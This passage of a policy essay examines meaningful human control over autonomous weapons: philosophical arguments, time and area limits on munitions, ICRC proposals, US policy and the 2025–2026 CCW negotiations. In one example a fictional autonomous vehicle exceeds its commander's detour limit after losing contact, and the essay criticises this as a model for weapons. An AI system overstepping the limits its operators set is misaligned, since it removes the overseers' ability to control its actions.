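2. Controlling a weapon doesn't require controlling every outcome. Soldiers who throw a grenade into a building cannot direct each fragment or be certain that no civilian is inside, yet they control the grenade.
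3. People can narrow what an autonomous weapon is able to do before they launch it.
4. If its users understand the weapon well enough to foresee reasonably what it will do under those constraints, the weapon extends their will.

Wood concludes that such a weapon is under meaningful human control and that its users remain responsible for what it does. He adopts the philosopher Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. On this view, people need to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop.

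The third premise is the most practical. Some constraints are physical. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Other constraints limit when and where the weapon is used. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell them from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but tanks may still be in the field.

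Users can also change the targeting rules. They might require several sensors to agree before a strike, raise the confidence the software needs to attack, or load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must not attack. On soft ground, where a tank causes little vibration, they might switch off the vibration sensor, because otherwise the weapon would rarely find a target.

Wood argues that if people had to control each attack as it happened, armies could not use many of their missile defences. The use of anti-tank mines, missiles that guide themselves after launch and even long-range artillery would also be questionable. He therefore thinks that requiring live control over individual attacks amounts to an undeclared ban.

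Wood also answers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who hold that a controlled system must respond to the relevant moral reasons. He compares the weapon to a thermostat that its owner can set only in the morning. A colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is due to visit, but the owner forgets, and the thermostat cools the office. The thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's condition, yet Wood thinks it is under the owner's control and the owner is at fault.

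The comparison works because the owner could have known about the visit in the morning. If the colleague had come unannounced at noon, the owner could not have prevented the harm despite being careful. Long attacks create the same difficulty. A grenade explodes within seconds, so little can change after the soldier throws it, but a munition that searches for six hours may strike in a situation that did not exist at launch. Wood accepts that users need to take more extensive precautions as the time and distance between launch and strike increase. He expects responsible use to require narrow limits on both, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch.

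Another problem is that Wood's definition can require very little. If a user knows that the anti-tank weapon may hit a bulldozer, takes some precautions and launches it anyway, Wood holds that the weapon is under control even when it hits one. The commander in the town described earlier, where 94 percent of matches would be wrong, could also foresee these errors and launch. On Wood's reasoning, that commander might control the weapon but use it unlawfully. Under the test of anticipating, directing and limiting effects, the commander would not have control, because the weapon cannot direct force at military trucks in that town.

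This disagreement is partly about words. Wood would treat a reckless launch as a failure to distinguish civilians from targets, while others would call it a loss of control. Wood's version has the advantage of making it hard for commanders to blame the machine. But it gives stronger support to conclusions about who is responsible than to conclusions about what the weapon will hit.

He is also right that a person's presence at the moment of the strike does not guarantee control. Someone who approves whatever a targeting program recommends may exercise less judgement than a commander who sets careful limits and then loses contact. Wood says that the person approving the recommendations "offloads" their will to the program. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people only rubber-stamp a machine's choices, a weapon that appears to be remote-controlled is in effect autonomous.

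### Would "meaningful human command" be better?

Hepworth and colleagues also want to do without constant oversight, but they would replace the idea of control with "meaningful human command". They credit the term to Devitt, who introduced it in 2023 and modelled it on advance care directives, in which patients say beforehand how doctors should treat them. In her version, people authorise well-bounded actions for a range of possible situations.

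Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, with the machine as the subordinate that chooses how to act within the commander's limits. They give two military reasons for the change: an enemy can disrupt the data links that live control depends on, and waiting for a person loses the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

Their main example is a fictional unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if it needs a detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

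This is sensible for an ambulance, since waiting at the tree could kill the patient, but it is a worrying model for a weapon. A munition that lost its link at the edge of its search area would, by the same reasoning, cross the boundary because the commander wanted the enemy's trucks destroyed. Wood's limits give control because the weapon stays within them when no one is supervising it, which is exactly when the vehicle in the story relaxes its limit.

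Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust possible with soldiers doesn't apply to a machine, though they say a commander can gain confidence in one through training and experience. They aim to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences rather than predict its every action. This is a problem for a weapon, because its users have to be able to anticipate whom it may harm. Designers could solve much of this problem by making the limits on targets, time and area absolute and leaving the machine free only within them. The proposal would then differ little from Wood's.

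### A desert depot and a town

Suppose drones have watched an enemy tank depot in the desert for three weeks. One track leads to it, and no civilian vehicle has used the track in that time. The commander launches a munition that is limited to attacking tanks within an area of 2 square kilometres for half an hour.

Boulanin and colleagues ask how predictable, observable and controllable an environment is, and whether an enemy can interfere. The depot is fairly predictable and observable. The commander can't close the track, but hardly anyone uses it, and jamming matters less because the attack does not depend on a radio link. The attack also meets Wood's conditions, because the commander knows what else the munition might confuse with a tank and has reason to think none of it is there. A tank crew might still try to surrender during the half hour, or the munition might mistake an armoured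 ambulance for a tank.

Meaningful human command also works at the depot if the boundary is absolute. The machine can choose which tank to attack first and from which direction. If the tanks drive off towards a village, a munition with a fixed boundary would not follow them past it, but a machine with more freedom to pursue the commander's aim might.

Suppose the commander wants to destroy two military trucks somewhere in the town with 3,000 civilian ones. Attacking at night helps much less here than it did on farmland, because although fewer trucks are moving, the parked ones are still there, and their owners are asleep in the buildings beside them. Confining the munition to one street for five minutes would help only if someone had seen a military truck there. That person would then have nearly selected the target already, and a guided weapon might work better.

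Treating control as command works no better for the attack in the town. A human platoon told to stop the enemy's supplies and spare civilians could watch who unloads a truck before attacking it. A munition that recognises only shape and heat could not carry out that order, however clearly the commander expressed it. Hepworth and colleagues base trust on competence at the assigned task, and published tests of recognition software give little reason to expect it in a town. By their own standards, both proposals therefore support the attack on the depot but count against the one in the town.

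### Must people be able to intervene during the attack?

Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, takes a stricter view in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. She argues that the law requires value judgements about a particular situation, so the main focus must be the user's control at the point of use, including during the attack, and human input at earlier phases cannot replace it. She adds that armed forces may need to design autonomous systems to work at human speed so that people have time to intervene.

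Much depends on how long before launch the limits are set, and by whom. Years before a war, engineers may set a munition's maximum flight time at six hours without knowing which road it will search. A commander who limits tonight's search to half an hour over the depot is judging this particular attack. Defina's objection is convincing against relying on the engineers' limits alone, but weaker against the commander's. Wood also puts the duty to set limits on the people who launch the weapon.

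Boulanin and colleagues agree that earlier involvement cannot replace control at the point of use, but they would require supervision only where there is a clear risk that events after activation will invalidate the user's assumptions. They think this risk exists in all but the most static and predictable settings. They allow that a weapon aimed at objects might not need a supervisor in some narrow circumstances. For a weapon aimed at people, they expect supervision or direct human control to be necessary in every case, because a person's status can change from moment to moment.

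This position is closer to Wood's than the slogans suggest, since the attack on the depot could be acceptable under both. They differ more over long missions. People who have no contact with the weapon cannot carry out the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell is in the air for only a minute or two. If the chance of a change that would make the commander call off the attack is 1 percent in any half hour, it is about 11 percent over six hours. A limit set in advance can replace the ability to intervene only while that chance is small, and in a busy town it may not stay small for even a few minutes.

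### What the limits cost

The most direct drawback of tight limits is that they make the weapon less useful militarily. In the truck model, cutting both search time and area lowers the chance of correctly matching at least one truck that arrives during the search from almost certain to about 9 percent. An army could fly 120 of these short missions to cover the same ground and hours, but without fresh checks between flights, the expected number of wrong matches would again total 6. Hepworth and colleagues think it paradoxical to acquire autonomous systems and then restrict them so far that their autonomy is of little use.

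Supervision also requires many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who recommend one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. An army that hopes to save personnel by using drones may prefer to set strict limits before launch, even if these make the drones less effective.

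Past military practice is a poor guide to how much the ICRC's proposed limits would restrict armed forces that want to use autonomous weapons in cities or with less supervision. In 2021 the ICRC said that the limits matched military practice at the time, which would suggest that they restrict little, but in the same statement it reported military interest in those uses.

Limits can also help an enemy who knows them. Enemy troops could keep their trucks under cover until a half-hour search ends, or move them into a town where autonomous weapons are not allowed to operate. Defina notes in Grounded Curiosity that modern combatants often hide among civilians without uniforms, and a limit that protects a town makes it a better hiding place. But any army that avoids bombing towns creates this incentive, and the law still forbids the enemy to use civilians as shields. The limit adds little military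 disadvantage if autonomous weapons could seldom have been used lawfully in the town anyway.

Electronic interference may weaken limits set before launch. A munition needs an accurate position to stay inside its area, and an enemy may jam its satellite navigation or send it false signals. Designers can make it stop attacking when its position is uncertain, but an army under pressure may be tempted to switch that safeguard off, as it might with one that makes a drone abort when it loses its radio link.

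Outsiders would find it hard to verify limits set in software. Two identical munitions may have different time limits, one of half an hour and the other of six hours, and a crew could change the setting between an inspection and a launch. Physical limits are easier to check, since an inspector can confirm that a munition has one warhead or a small fuel tank. But a fuel tank sets the same maximum flight time for every mission, so it cannot be adjusted to what a commander knows about a particular road.

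Wood sets this problem aside by assuming that states act in good faith, since no rule would matter to those that don't. But an army may sincerely accept a limit and then loosen it in a battle it is losing. Its enemy, unable to check whether the army is keeping to the limit, may loosen its own limits first. A tamper-resistant record of the settings at launch would help investigators after a wrong strike, but only if the army responsible agreed to hand it over.

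## What do the law and states require?

International law requires people who use an autonomous weapon to limit its effects, but apart from the rules on mines, no treaty sets a maximum time or area for the weapon's search. In November 2026 the member states of the CCW gave themselves until 2028 to work out an instrument on these weapons, and they have not decided whether it will be binding. For now, whether a commander may send a munition to search a road for six hours depends on general rules that states interpret differently and on each country's military policy.

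### Does existing law already require control over effects?

The ICRC thinks the law requires human control over autonomous weapons, and its argument begins with the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Under the First Additional Protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, use a weapon that they cannot direct at one, or use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. In the town with 3,000 civilian trucks, the munition fails the second test because its users cannot direct it at the two military trucks. A munition that found the right truck could still be unlawful if its warhead would also bring down the houses on both sides of the street.

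Some weapons fail these tests wherever people use them. The ICRC suspects this may be true of opaque autonomous weapons, for example those whose functioning changes after activation through machine learning. Their users cannot understand or predict what the weapons will do, so they cannot control the effects. Other autonomous weapons pass in some places, such as the desert depot, and fail in others, so their users have to justify each attack.

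The rules on precautions apply to the people who plan or decide upon an attack. Even states that disagree about much else accept that machines have no legal duties. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), records provisional agreement that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A commander who has to judge beforehand whether civilian harm would be excessive needs some basis for estimating that harm, and so must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects as well as limit them.

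Israel objects that control is only a means of obeying the law, so the amount of control makes no legal difference if an attack satisfies distinction, proportionality and precautions. But the ban on indiscriminate attacks concerns what attackers are able to do, so firing a weapon whose effects nobody can limit is unlawful even if, by luck, it hurts no civilian. The two views are closer on this point than the debate suggests. They differ more over whether the law also requires particular forms of control, such as a supervisor or a time limit.

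Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and picking out the individual person or object. A commander can do some of this work for a whole class of objects before launch. Picking out the individual object has to wait until the weapon finds one, and existing treaties do not specify whether a machine may perform this task.

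### The ICRC's two proposed bans

The ICRC's argument gives users a standard for each attack. It also wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright.

One proposed ban would cover *unpredictable* weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. This overlaps with the existing ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so a state that shares the ICRC's view of the law would give up little by accepting it. Engineers usually cannot fully explain why a trained image classifier assigned a particular label, so the ban could cover most weapons that recognise targets by machine learning, or almost none, depending on how strictly states interpret "sufficiently".

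The other ban would cover *anti-personnel* autonomous weapons, which target people. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed prohibiting weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would also cover weapons whose target profiles represent people in some other way. It would not cover a weapon that targets tanks, even though a strike would probably kill the crew.

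The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not create a significant risk of violations. This judgment does not prove that every such attack would be unlawful. Soldiers could still try to surrender even in a fenced strip along a front line with no civilians in it, an example that a defender of these weapons might give.

The ICRC's other reasons do not depend on battlefield conditions. If armies develop these weapons, police forces may use them too, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. A ban on making the weapons might prevent both, but a commander's careful judgement about one attack cannot.

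The ICRC points out that states have banned some weapons before armies used them widely, including certain exploding bullets in 1868 and, later, lasers designed to blind. These precedents better support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people than rules for autonomous weapons in general, since navies have already used one kind, the Phalanx gun, for more than four decades.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants the limits on targets, time, area, situation and supervision discussed earlier. It acknowledges that some of its proposals go beyond existing IHL. A government can therefore accept the ICRC's argument about control over effects and still reject both bans.

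### Why states disagree about new rules

Austria wants a treaty because it doubts that states will interpret the existing rules in the same way. At a meeting in September 2026 to prepare for the November conference, its delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. The delegate said that technology was advancing too quickly to wait, and that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not resolve the questions the experts had left open.

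Russia argued the opposite at the same meeting, according to the unofficial United Nations transcript. It said that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing argument for preventive bans or restrictions. In its view, these weapons have large advantages and could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its own methods. It also opposes moving the subject to another forum.

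The claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm is plausible for some weapons. A missile-defence gun on a ship protects the crew and endangers few civilians, and a munition that recognises tanks well might do less damage than an artillery barrage. But published tests provide little support for the claim in towns, and a treaty could restrict weapons there without affecting the ship's gun. Letting each state choose its own methods does not address Austria's concern, because one state might count a live supervisor as control and another might count writing the software as control.

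According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate wanted the text to refer directly to applicable IHL. The delegate was concerned that a broader reference to "international law" could import obligations from other fields of law into the conduct of hostilities. Panama and Bangladesh wanted the broader reference because they consider human rights law and other rules relevant in some circumstances.

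Turkey explained its position in the most detail, in a statement its delegate read a few hours before the GGE adopted its report. Turkey was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. It has not joined the First Additional Protocol, and it said that the word "must" in the text binds each state only as far as that state's existing obligations go. It did not accept that these passages reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It also did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument.

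According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey also said that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and production or require anyone to share source code or training data. It understood the limits on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions that a human had authorised in advance, including those for navigation and self-protection.

Turkey's statement is good evidence for Austria's concern about differing interpretations. The same sentence about precautions may impose a narrower duty on Turkey than on Austria, which has joined the protocol. A binding treaty with its own definitions could remove some of this difference. It would also require Turkey to accept duties it says it does not have, which helps explain why Turkey prefers to keep the text as a technical reference.

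### The American directive

The United States has preferred national policy and voluntary commitments. In 2021 it proposed that the CCW's members spend two years considering a code of conduct, but Human Rights Watch reported at the time that the idea received little support. Its own policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. The title page of the published directive lists no changes since it took effect.

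The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons systems requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

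The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input before continuing. This would rule out a munition that kept searching for targets after its half hour was over. But the limit depends on the commander's intentions, not the traffic on the ground, so a commander who ordered a six-hour search of 20 square kilometres would satisfy it, though the search might still be unlawful.

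Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the directive's recognition that human judgement has value, but objected that neither version explains what level is "appropriate" or who decides. It also noted that the new version changed "shall" to "will", which could make a requirement read as a prediction. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had only followed its style guide.

The revision kept the directive's basic approach. Michael Horowitz, who had written about meaningful human control with Scharre and by then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, called it "not a major policy change". He told reporters that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

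A vague standard has some use inside one military, where officials can apply it differently to a ship's gun and a loitering munition, and superiors can overrule a poor judgement. It reassures other countries much less, because they cannot check how American officials interpret "appropriate" and the department can rewrite the directive without consulting them.

### The December 2025 draft

The GGE's drafts tried to define human control more precisely. The December text was provisional, since the group had agreed that no part was settled until the whole was agreed. It would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances". This is close to the ICRC's argument. Because the test depends on the circumstances, a weapon could be lawful in one place and unlawful in another.

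The draft then said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the weapons' use and effects within the law. The word "meaningful" did not appear. States were to secure this control through a series of measures:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethical considerations;
- ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
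- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects", to reduce the likely harm to civilians.

The draft gave a purpose for the last measure but did not define "military objects". The ICRC interpreted the term as objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A broader interpretation might have included a requisitioned bus, which would have defeated much of the measure's purpose.

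Under other parts of the draft, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. They were also to test weapons in realistic conditions, train operators and take steps against automation bias. The draft's prohibitions and measures had to guide the design and development of weapons as well as their use.

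### How the text changed by September 2026

The Chair circulated a draft of the group's final report on 7 July 2026. By the ICRC's account, the draft kept the prohibition on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit, and set requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It no longer restricted the weapons to military objectives by nature, but it still included the limits on scale. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered to the group on 1 September, listed limits on the type of target, time, space and number of engagements among the points that delegates should retain.

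The last session opened on 31 August, and the text weakened during the week. The Chair's suggested revisions to the measures omitted the limit on the number of engagements. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it because it gave concrete guidance on how large an operation may be. Without it, a single-warhead munition and a drone that can strike eight trucks could have the same limits on time and area, although the drone could repeat a mistake seven times.

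On 3 September the Chair removed the paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called what remained a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package, according to the United Nations transcript. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept the text as it stood.

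The group was supposed to finish on Friday 4 September. That afternoon the Chair suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing its official date. The report is therefore officially dated 4 September, although the delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

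According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the delegates adopted a report that characterises autonomous weapons, affirms that the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. The final version omits the references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support.

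The adopted report's loss of predictability and the related terms is less drastic when compared with the December draft, which did not contain them either. That draft required people to understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. The Chair said in September that the adopted measures likewise rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He had earlier acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in this part of the text as agreed terms of IHL. Still, a commander's understanding of a weapon is harder to establish than the weapon's reliability, which testers can measure.

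Accounts of the report's legal scope also differ slightly. Human Rights Watch says that the delegates narrowed it from all international law to IHL alone. The Chair, presenting the report a week later, spoke of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had suggested similar wording during the session, borrowed from the preamble of the CCW. The Chair's phrase is narrower than "international law", but a lawyer could argue that it includes some human rights law, parts of which still apply during war.

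### Why the word "human" moved

During the last session, the Chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

Israel supported the change because, its delegate said, the old phrase was presented as a single concept and was easy to read as meaning continuous human control over the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom had a different reason. It said that states control their armed forces and weapons in many ways, and that human mechanisms are only part of this. In its view, people must make the judgements that the law requires, and measures of control then put those judgements into effect.

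A munition with a fixed boundary illustrates the British point. A commander decides that the weapon may search 2 square kilometres around the depot, and the software turns it back at the edge. The software enforces a human judgement, so the boundary seems to contribute to control even though no person is steering.

The British delegate was answering Portugal, which had said control must be inherently human. Human Rights Watch likewise wanted "human" attached to both words. Their concern is also reasonable. If software can supply the control, a state might say a weapon is under control because the weapon's own program decides when to hold fire. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the draft still said that humans exercise the control. Canada added that people could exercise this control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack.

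The new phrase fits both main views in the debate. The ICRC can rely on it because the commander's boundary controls the weapon's effects. Turkey can also accept it because Turkey has stated on record that the phrase does not require constant direct human control at every phase of use. The phrase's practical effect therefore depends largely on the measures that states have to take.

### Duties or options?

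The December draft said that states "should" secure control through a list of measures, which it introduced with "inter alia" ("among other things"). A state could read the list as requirements to which others may be added, or as options to choose from.

Bangladesh's delegate warned against the second reading, saying that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC argued that all the measures are required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Panama, like Ireland, wanted compulsory language in the opening words. Canada disagreed, saying that the right measures depend on the context and that the measures are neither existing obligations nor a set that states must apply in full.

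The ICRC argued that the measures were modest. They set no numerical limits on the size of the area or the length of the operation. Some required only that users be able to do something, such as deactivate the weapon, not that they do it. The measures also reflected what armed forces already do with existing weapons. The ICRC concluded that diluting such general measures further would make them meaningless.

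This argument is persuasive, but a duty to limit time and area guarantees little if it sets no figures. An army would comply if it confined its munition to half an hour over 2 square kilometres. It would also comply with six hours over 20 square kilometres, although the expected number of wrong matches in the earlier truck model would then be 120 times as high. The limits must be strict enough to satisfy the general rules of IHL, but there is still disagreement about what those rules require.

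A duty to set limits would still be more useful than an option, because someone would have to choose a limit before each attack and might later have to explain it. If a munition in its fifth hour of operation struck a clinic, investigators could ask why the commander had allowed six hours. Under Canada's approach, the commander could answer that no time limit had been necessary in that context, and investigators would have to show that this judgement was unreasonable.

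Canada also has a point, because a limit on the number of engagements could be dangerous for a ship that faces more missiles than its gun is allowed to shoot at, and a self-destruct mechanism makes little sense for a gun bolted to a deck. The ICRC's position can accommodate these cases, since the ICRC accepts that the details will differ. A ship's crew could set the limit at the number of rounds on board, but such a limit would barely restrict the crew and would add almost nothing to their control.

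The adopted report did not end the dispute. The Chair described control and human judgement as a "requirement", while Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase adds no standard beyond existing international humanitarian law. The group recommended that the November conference endorse the text "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so any state can reopen these points.

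### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations on a set of rules, but the member states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV.

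The GGE will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, alongside other possible measures. According to A News, the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, which may be a binding protocol. The emphasis on applying existing law suits states that see no need for new duties, but it does not exclude the bans that the ICRC wants.

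The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States had also asked for five years instead of two, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, which reproduces a German news report. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure led the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, and that the final talks ran past four in the morning. The procedural disputes also kept the conference from regularly scheduled reviews of the existing protocols, including those on mines and incendiary weapons.

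Germany took a middle position, ready to negotiate a binding protocol but also willing to consider another mandate that everyone could accept. Germany and France together favour a two-tier approach that would ban fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and regulate weapons with autonomous functions. A weapon that its users have confined to the tank depot would presumably belong to the second tier, but Germany did not say in its statement where the line between the tiers lies.

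Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". According to A News, she acknowledged that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and said that one was still possible. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, stressed that after more than ten years of discussion, states had agreed to start work on an international instrument.

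The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained of a "watered-down mandate" and criticised the exclusion of observers from many of the talks. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The two assessments use different benchmarks. A mandate to develop an instrument by a fixed date is progress from the GGE's earlier mandate, which was to formulate elements of a possible instrument. But it is a delay compared with what Guterres and the seven states had asked for, and the states that opposed binding rules in November will have the same power to block them in 2028.

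### How many states want a treaty?

Published counts of supporters range from about 70 to 163, mainly because people were counting different things.

| When in 2026 | Count | What the states supported |
|---|---|---|
| August | More than 70, of which 66 are CCW members | Negotiations based on the GGE's draft |
| September | 76, of which 70 are CCW members | Moving to negotiations |
| October | 163 | A UN resolution calling for negotiation of an instrument |
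| November | More than 95 | A treaty, as expressed during the conference |

The August figure and the September count of CCW members both come from Stop Killer Robots (2026). The small increase probably reflects states that joined the call during the GGE's last session. Seventy is about 55 percent of the CCW's 128 members, so a majority was already willing to negotiate.

The much larger October figure comes from the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members. The CCW has only 128 members, so at least 35 of the 163 states do not belong to it. Voting for a resolution is also a weaker commitment than offering to negotiate on a particular draft. A state may support negotiations in general and still reject a ban on weapons that target people. Headlines that 163 states want a ban therefore overstate what those states supported.

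The resolution fits a gradual change in the Assembly's language. The previous year, in resolution 80/57, the General Assembly had asked the CCW's members to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Like the September figure, the November figure comes from Stop Killer Robots, but it is broader because it counts support for a treaty in general.

The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a treaty that the other 127 want. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another place to negotiate, and states have gone outside the CCW before to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Outside the CCW, supporters could adopt a treaty without the consent of the United States, Russia or Israel, but it would not bind those countries unless they joined.
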